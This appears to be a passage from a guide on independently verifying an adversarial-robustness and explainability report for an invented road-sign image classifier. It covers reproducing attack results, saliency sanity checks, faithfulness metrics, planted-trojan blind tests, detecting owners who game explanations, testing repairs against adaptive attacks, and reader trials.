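An outside laboratory can use the developer's package to rerun the attacks on the invented road-sign classifier and see whether it again gets 496 of the 800 pictures right. If it does, the robust accuracy is reproducible. But the heat maps could still highlight the wrong part of the picture, the testers could have missed a worse weakness, and the purchasing manager could still misunderstand the summary. Each of these problems needs its own test. The pass marks below are suggestions, and whoever commissions the report should set them before anyone sees a result.

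| Question | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone else reproduce the numbers? | A second laboratory reruns the attacks, then repeats the test on new pictures | Differences no larger than random seeds and sampling can explain |
| Does the explanation identify the real cause? | Attacks confined to known pixels; removing or restoring the highlighted region | Clearly better than random regions of the same size and than an edge detector, on new pictures |
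| Does the procedure find weaknesses known to exist? | Blind test on models with planted flaws and on clean models | At least 17 of 20 flaws found, at most 3 false alarms on 20 clean models |
| Do readers decide better with the report? | Randomised trial with questions that have right answers | More right answers than with another document, and at least 80% right on the most important question |

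### Reproducing the numbers

For the quickest check, the laboratory reuses the 272 altered pictures that turned right answers into wrong ones instead of running a new attack. It measures the largest change in each picture and runs them all through the model with the stated checksum. No change should exceed 8/255, and every picture should still cause an error. If both hold, robust accuracy on these 800 pictures is at most 62%, even if the attack code has bugs.

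Next, the laboratory reruns the attacks with new random seeds. Without an attack, it should get 768 correct answers again, though rounding differences between hardware may change the answer for a borderline picture. Under attack, the count will vary slightly between runs. If five runs by the original testers left between 493 and 499 pictures correct, a sixth run with 480 needs an explanation. If the laboratory gets a lower figure because it used a better attack, the report should use that figure.

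The last step is to repeat the test on 800 new photographs. Two samples of the same size differ by chance, and 95% of the time the difference will be within

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the accuracy and n is the number of pictures in each sample. The margin is about 5 percentage points for the overall accuracy of 62% and about 9 points for the 35% accuracy on stop signs. A new overall result of 58% would be within the margin, but 50% would suggest that the first set of pictures was unusually easy.

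### Attacks confined to known pixels

Testers seldom know which pixels caused a misclassification, so they have nothing to compare an explanation with. Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, solved this by restricting the attack to one region of each picture. They started with 112 of their own photographs, which could not have been in the network's training data, and divided each into regions by colour. They then attacked up to ten regions per photograph, one at a time, altering each until the network classified the picture as a wolf spider. This gave them 608 altered pictures.

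They scored explanations by their overlap with the attacked region, using the Jaccard index:

J = pixels in both the explanation and the region / pixels in at least one of them

Suppose an attacker changes 100 pixels of a 1,024-pixel picture. An explanation that highlights 100 pixels, 60 of them in the attacked region, scores 60/140, or 0.43. Choosing 100 pixels at random would score about 0.05.

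The study compared three attribution methods and ranked them from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on each picture. Classic salience uses the gradient. Guided backpropagation also uses the gradient but discards negative contributions on the way back through the network. LIME varies patches of the picture and fits a simple model to the results.

| Method | Mean rank by overlap |
|---|---|
| LIME | 1.36 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.06 |
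| Classic salience | 2.58 |

All three methods did clearly better than random pixels. They also highlighted pixels outside the attacked region, which may be correct because unaltered pixels can contribute to the wrong answer. The ranks show which method did best but not how much of the region it found. LIME may have had an advantage because it works with patches of similar colour and the attacks filled regions of that kind, although the researchers used a different program to divide the pictures.

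A good score on attacks confined to part of a picture may not carry over to attacks on the whole picture. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, attacked whole pictures and found that most saliency methods produced maps that looked the same before and after the attack. Only the maps from their own modified version of guided backpropagation changed visibly.

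For the road-sign classifier, the testers can attack the edge strip, the lettering and the background separately and check whether the heat map highlights the part they attacked. If it highlights the edge no matter which part they attack, the heat map is not evidence that the edge matters.

### Randomising the model

A heat map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and draws the map again after each step. The other trains a new network on shuffled labels, so that it memorises its training pictures without learning anything general about the classes. In both cases the map should change a great deal.

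When the weights were random, maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM stayed almost the same. The maps that barely changed resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any model. With integrated gradients, another common method, a bird's outline was still visible after several parts of the network had random weights, but the map's positive and negative values had stopped correlating with the original almost immediately. Testers should therefore calculate the correlation between maps, with signs included, instead of comparing them by eye.

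Guided backpropagation failed this check but came second in the test with confined attacks. This may be because an attack leaves fine noise in its region, which a method that traces edges would pick up even if it used little information from the model. Running an edge detector on the same attacked pictures would show whether this is happening.

The result of the check depends on the data, so testers should run it on their own classifier and pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that guided backpropagation passed on specially designed tasks, such as pictures with several objects where only one determined the label. Passing shows only that the map depends on the model, so the map can still highlight the wrong region.

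### Removing or restoring the highlighted region

Two common tests of faithfulness measure how the classifier's score s changes when testers remove a region R, or keep only that region:

comprehensiveness = s(whole picture) − s(picture without R)

sufficiency = s(whole picture) − s(R alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the classifier needs the highlighted region, and low sufficiency, because that region alone is nearly enough to produce the score. The two tests can rank explanations differently. Suppose the classifier gives another stop sign a score of 0.90, and one explanation highlights the lettering while a second highlights the border.

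| Highlighted region | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Border | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The first test ranks the border above the lettering, and the second reverses that order. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals also occur between these tests and a third, infidelity, which compares the score changes predicted from an explanation with the actual ones. They argue that testers have to justify their choice of test by the claim being made and how people will use the explanation. The right test for a claim that an attacker needs only the edge strip is an attack confined to that strip, while restoring the strip is the right test for a claim that the existing attack depends on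 it.

Another check is to add up the attributions and compare the total with the change in score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that some methods pass this check automatically. SHAP is one of them, so passing doesn't show that it has identified the features that matter.

The result of a removal test depends on what replaces the removed pixels, which makes these tests harder to trust. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the order changed with the replacement. They warn that someone could choose a replacement to favour a particular method. None of the existing replacements they tried both removed the information and kept the picture reasonably natural. Their own replacement, generated separately for each model, was a better compromise.

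Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found a similar problem with a breast-scan classifier. They removed the most important patches first and measured the classifier's average remaining confidence, so lower figures are better.

| Replacement | Random order | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.383 | 0.332 |
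| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.388 | 0.323 |
| Network ignores the patch | 0.512 | 0.417 | 0.336 |

With black patches, even Grad-CAM was barely distinguishable from a random order. When the network ignored the patches, which only some designs allow, both methods were clearly better than random. Poolpol and colleagues write that replacing patches with a fixed value makes the methods perform about as well as random, but their figures show this only for black patches. With white patches, Grad-CAM was still much better than random. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking of methods may not hold for more accurate classifiers.

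Elaborate explanation methods also need to be compared with simple ones. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, examined methods that use large image generators to improve integrated gradients. They found that integrated gradients without a generator worked as well as these methods or better when it started from random noise instead of a black picture. They also found that the developers of one method had steered it with a reward trained on the metric they later used to judge it, so a high score on that metric is unsurprising.

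Restoring original pixels avoids most of these problems. Any mixture of an attacked picture and its original stays within the same 8/255 budget, so the testers don't have to black out or grey out part of the picture. On the road signs, restoring the edge strip corrected far more errors than restoring the lettering. Attacks confined to the strip also succeeded far more often than attacks on random patches, so the claim about the edge strip passes both checks.

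### Planted flaws as known answers

Testers can also plant a flaw in a model and see whether their methods find it. They usually plant a backdoor, also called a trojan, because they then know exactly which pattern triggers the error. *XAI-Units* (2025) similarly uses small constructed models whose correct attributions can be derived from their formulas.

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted triggers in 36 image classifiers and tested seven attribution methods on them. For each attacked picture, they drew a box around the area the method highlighted and measured its overlap with the trigger. They then restored the original pixels inside the box and counted how often the classifier's answer became correct again (the "recovering rate").

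No method was best in every test. On one network, covering parts of the picture in turn (occlusion) recovered 93% of the answers when a small trigger sat in the corner, but only 15% when a larger one appeared in random places. LIME had the highest recovery rate on most of the 18 models with several triggers. On four of these models it reached 100% although the overlap was only 0.17 or 0.18, probably because its box was much larger than the trigger. A box around the whole picture would also recover every answer, so testers need to report the size of the box. In other cases the box missed a few trigger pixels, which were enough to cause the error.

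*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) argues that Lin and colleagues could not guarantee that the trigger alone caused the change in answer. Its benchmark, which includes road signs, restores individual pixels instead of a box. It measures whether confidence in the attacker's class falls and confidence in the correct class returns. Both measurements matter because a change that works like a second attack could lower confidence in the attacker's class without restoring confidence in the correct one.

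These tests compare maps with triggers, but a report also has to help people. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in one network. Some were triggered by a small patch, some by a visual style such as jaguar fur, and some by an ordinary object, such as a fork that made the network label a picture as a "cicada". The researchers first tested 16 attribution tools on pictures that contained a patch trigger, and most struggled to highlight the trigger better than an edge detector did.

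They then tested nine methods that generate or select pictures to reveal a trigger without an example of it. They surveyed 1,000 people, 100 for each method and 100 for all nine combined, and asked them to pick each trigger from eight options. People using the best single method chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, but no method helped people find the style triggers. Pictures of what individual neurons respond to helped less than pictures of what the wrong class responds to, which is another reason to keep component findings out of the buyer's summary.

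*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a later contest in which a new method beat the 49%. Entrants also had to identify four secret triggers, and two of the five entries identified all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). Both of those entries compared the altered network with a clean one. A buyer's laboratory rarely has a clean copy of a product, so it should expect to do worse.

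The largest programme of this kind was TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran with independent tests on hidden models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, write that working backwards to find the trigger was arguably the most successful approach. But methods that worked on one kind of AI often failed on another. Flaws should therefore be planted in models that resemble the product and were trained on similar data. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a separate contest for models that predict measurements over time.

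### A blind test with 40 models

Suppose someone outside the testing team prepares 40 versions of the road-sign classifier and plants one flaw in each of 20 of them. The testers run their whole procedure without knowing which versions were altered. A flaw counts as found only if they identify both the trigger and the wrong answer it causes.

| | Result | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
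| False alarms on clean models | 3 of 20 | 15% | 5% to 36% |

The procedure barely passes, but an alarm on a real product may still be wrong. If only 20 of 200 models had such a flaw, the testers would find 17 of them but also raise false alarms on 27 of the 180 clean models, so only 17 of 44 alarms, or 39%, would be right. The testers should confirm each alarm by testing the suspected trigger on new pictures.

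Some alarms on clean models may be real. Reese and colleagues found that ordinary training can create "natural" trojans when a model learns a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. If a suspected trigger reliably fools one of the three clean models, the testers have found a weakness that nobody planted.

The testers should also list the results by type of flaw. If they found all 16 flaws that a patch or object triggers but only one of the four that a style triggers, the overall rate would still be 85%, despite an almost complete failure on styles. The rate for real weaknesses would probably be lower, since Casper and colleagues note that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, which may make them easier to find.

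### When the owner wants the explanations to look good

A model's owner can get a reassuring heat map without changing the model. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Mao and colleagues, 2022) shows two independent runs of LIME that produced different heat maps for the same picture. The owner could rerun LIME until it produces a map that looks harmless, or choose whichever method and pictures look best.

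Gan and colleagues propose drawing a map for each of many slightly noisy copies of the picture and counting how often a region's score exceeds a threshold. If the region's typical (median) score were below the threshold, each copy would exceed it at most half the time. The probability of exceeding it in 18 of 20 copies would then be at most 0.02%. This test can reveal a map that depends on chance, but it can't detect one that is consistently wrong.

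Changing the model is a more serious form of manipulation. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) reviews work in which researchers retrained a model so that its maps no longer highlighted the relevant regions, while keeping its accuracy. Other researchers explained a biased model through a simplified imitation that used harmless features in place of the sensitive ones. Randomising the weights would not catch either trick, because it tests the attribution method and not whether the owner is honest.

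| What the owner does | Check that can expose it |
|---|---|
| Selects a favourable map from many runs, methods or pictures | The buyer chooses pictures at random and fixes the method and settings first |
| Retrains the model to draw attention to a harmless region | Confined attacks and restoration tests by an outside laboratory |
| Makes the model behave differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP and LIME use | Pairs of realistic inputs that differ only in the feature under suspicion |
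| Publishes a simplified model without the sensitive feature | Change that feature in real inputs and see whether the original model's answers change |
| Submits a safer model for testing than the one on sale | Compare checksums, then run the same pictures through the product |

### Repair as a test of the explanation

If the edge strip is the weak point, strengthening it should make the attack less successful. Suppose the developer retrains the road-sign classifier with attacks on the strip, and the new version still reads the same 96 stop signs correctly when it isn't under attack. The testers repeat the old attack, then design an adaptive attack against the retrained model.

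| What the attacker may change | Errors before repair, of 96 | After repair, old attack | After repair, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 61 | 38 | 57 |
| Edge strip only | 43 | 9 | 12 |
| Same area within the lettering | 15 | 22 | 41 |
| Same area in random patches | 13 | 13 | 15 |

Under the old attack, the repair seems to have removed more than a third of the errors, but the adaptive attack shows that most of the weakness has moved to the lettering. The repaired classifier is hardly safer, although the explanation was right about the original model, since protecting the strip made attacks on it much less successful.

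The developer also needs a comparison model that gets the same amount of training with attacks on random patches, because training on attacked pictures often helps no matter where the changes are. If the comparison model resists attacks on the edge strip as well as the repaired model does, the heat map contributed nothing to the repair.

An adaptive attack matters because many published repairs are tested only against attackers who don't know about them. Gu and Tresp regained some accuracy by disturbing the pixels that their maps highlighted, but they assumed the attacker didn't know about their method. Reese and colleagues consider removing planted trojans completely an unsolved problem, since some of the weakness may remain after a repair. A report should therefore state that particular attacks no longer work, not that the weakness is gone.

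For the road-sign classifier, a reasonable pass mark would be at most half the original number of errors under the adaptive attack, or 30 of 96. No other class should lose more than five percentage points of robust accuracy, and accuracy without an attack should stay at 95% or higher. The repair in the table fails the first condition.

### A small trial with readers

Published reader studies mostly tested other kinds of documents, so the authors of a vulnerability report need to test their own. They could recruit 60 purchasing managers who have no connection with the product and assign each at random to the poor draft of the road-sign summary or the revised version. Everyone then answers the same eight questions, which the authors wrote before the trial. They might include these five:

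| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| May the car act on the classifier's answer alone? | No |
| Will the classifier misread most stop signs on an ordinary drive? | No |
| Do the results show how it copes with stickers? | No |
| A rival gets more signs right overall under the same attack, but only 50 of 200 stop signs. Is it the better choice for stop signs? | No |
| Is it worth waiting for a sticker test before buying? | Yes |

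The right answer to the other three should also be "yes", because otherwise a manager who rejected everything would score well without understanding the report. The test should also record how confident each manager is, because a confident wrong answer is more likely to lead to a bad purchase.

Suppose managers who read the revised version average 6.1 correct answers and those who read the draft average 4.7. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of about 1.6, the 95% interval for the difference is 0.6 to 2.2 answers. The revised version must also reach the 80% mark on the most important question, whether the car may act on the classifier alone. It does so if 27 of its 30 readers answer correctly, compared with 16 of 30 who read the draft. If only 20 do, the authors should rewrite the opening sentence and test it on new readers, even if the average score is good.

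This trial compares two summaries, so it can't show whether the whole report is worth the effort of producing it. That would require another group that receives only the classifier's accuracy when it is not under attack.

### Judging someone else's report

A buyer or regulator can check most of the following without running an attack.

| What to check | Reason to question the report |
|---|---|
| Model version | No checksum, or one that does not match the product |
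| Attacker and budget | No pixel scale, or changes so large that people could no longer recognise the picture |
| Counts | Percentages without counts, or rows that do not add up |
| Strength of the attacks | A single attack, no adaptive attack, or signs that the attacks were failing |
| Independence | Only the seller has run the test |
| Worst class or group | The testers chose it and measured it on the same pictures |
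| Heat maps | No comparison with random regions, or no account of how the testers chose the pictures |
| Ability to find flaws | No blind test, or a success rate without false alarms |
| Severity | A label without the use, the attacker and the harm |
| Repairs | Tested only with the attack that guided them |
| Readers | Nobody outside the project has answered questions about the summary |
| Omissions | No list of what the testers left out |

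Few reports will pass every check. The lack of a reader trial is a reason to ask for clarification, but the main figures are almost useless without both the model version and the attack budget.

Even a good report goes out of date. The deployer should ask for a new test when:

- the developer retrains, compresses or repairs the model;
- the camera, the cropping software or a safeguard such as the map check changes;
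- someone wants to use the classifier for a new purpose;
- a new attack substantially lowers the robust accuracy of similar models;
- somebody attacks the product in use;
- a year has passed since the last test.

A model used for a new purpose may need only a new exposure rating if the attacker can do the same things as before. A retrained model needs to be tested with the full set of attacks. Running the old altered pictures through it is a useful first step that takes only minutes, and any that still fool the model prove that the weakness remains. But the testers made those pictures for the old weights, so the retrained model may classify them all correctly and still fail against new attacks made for it.
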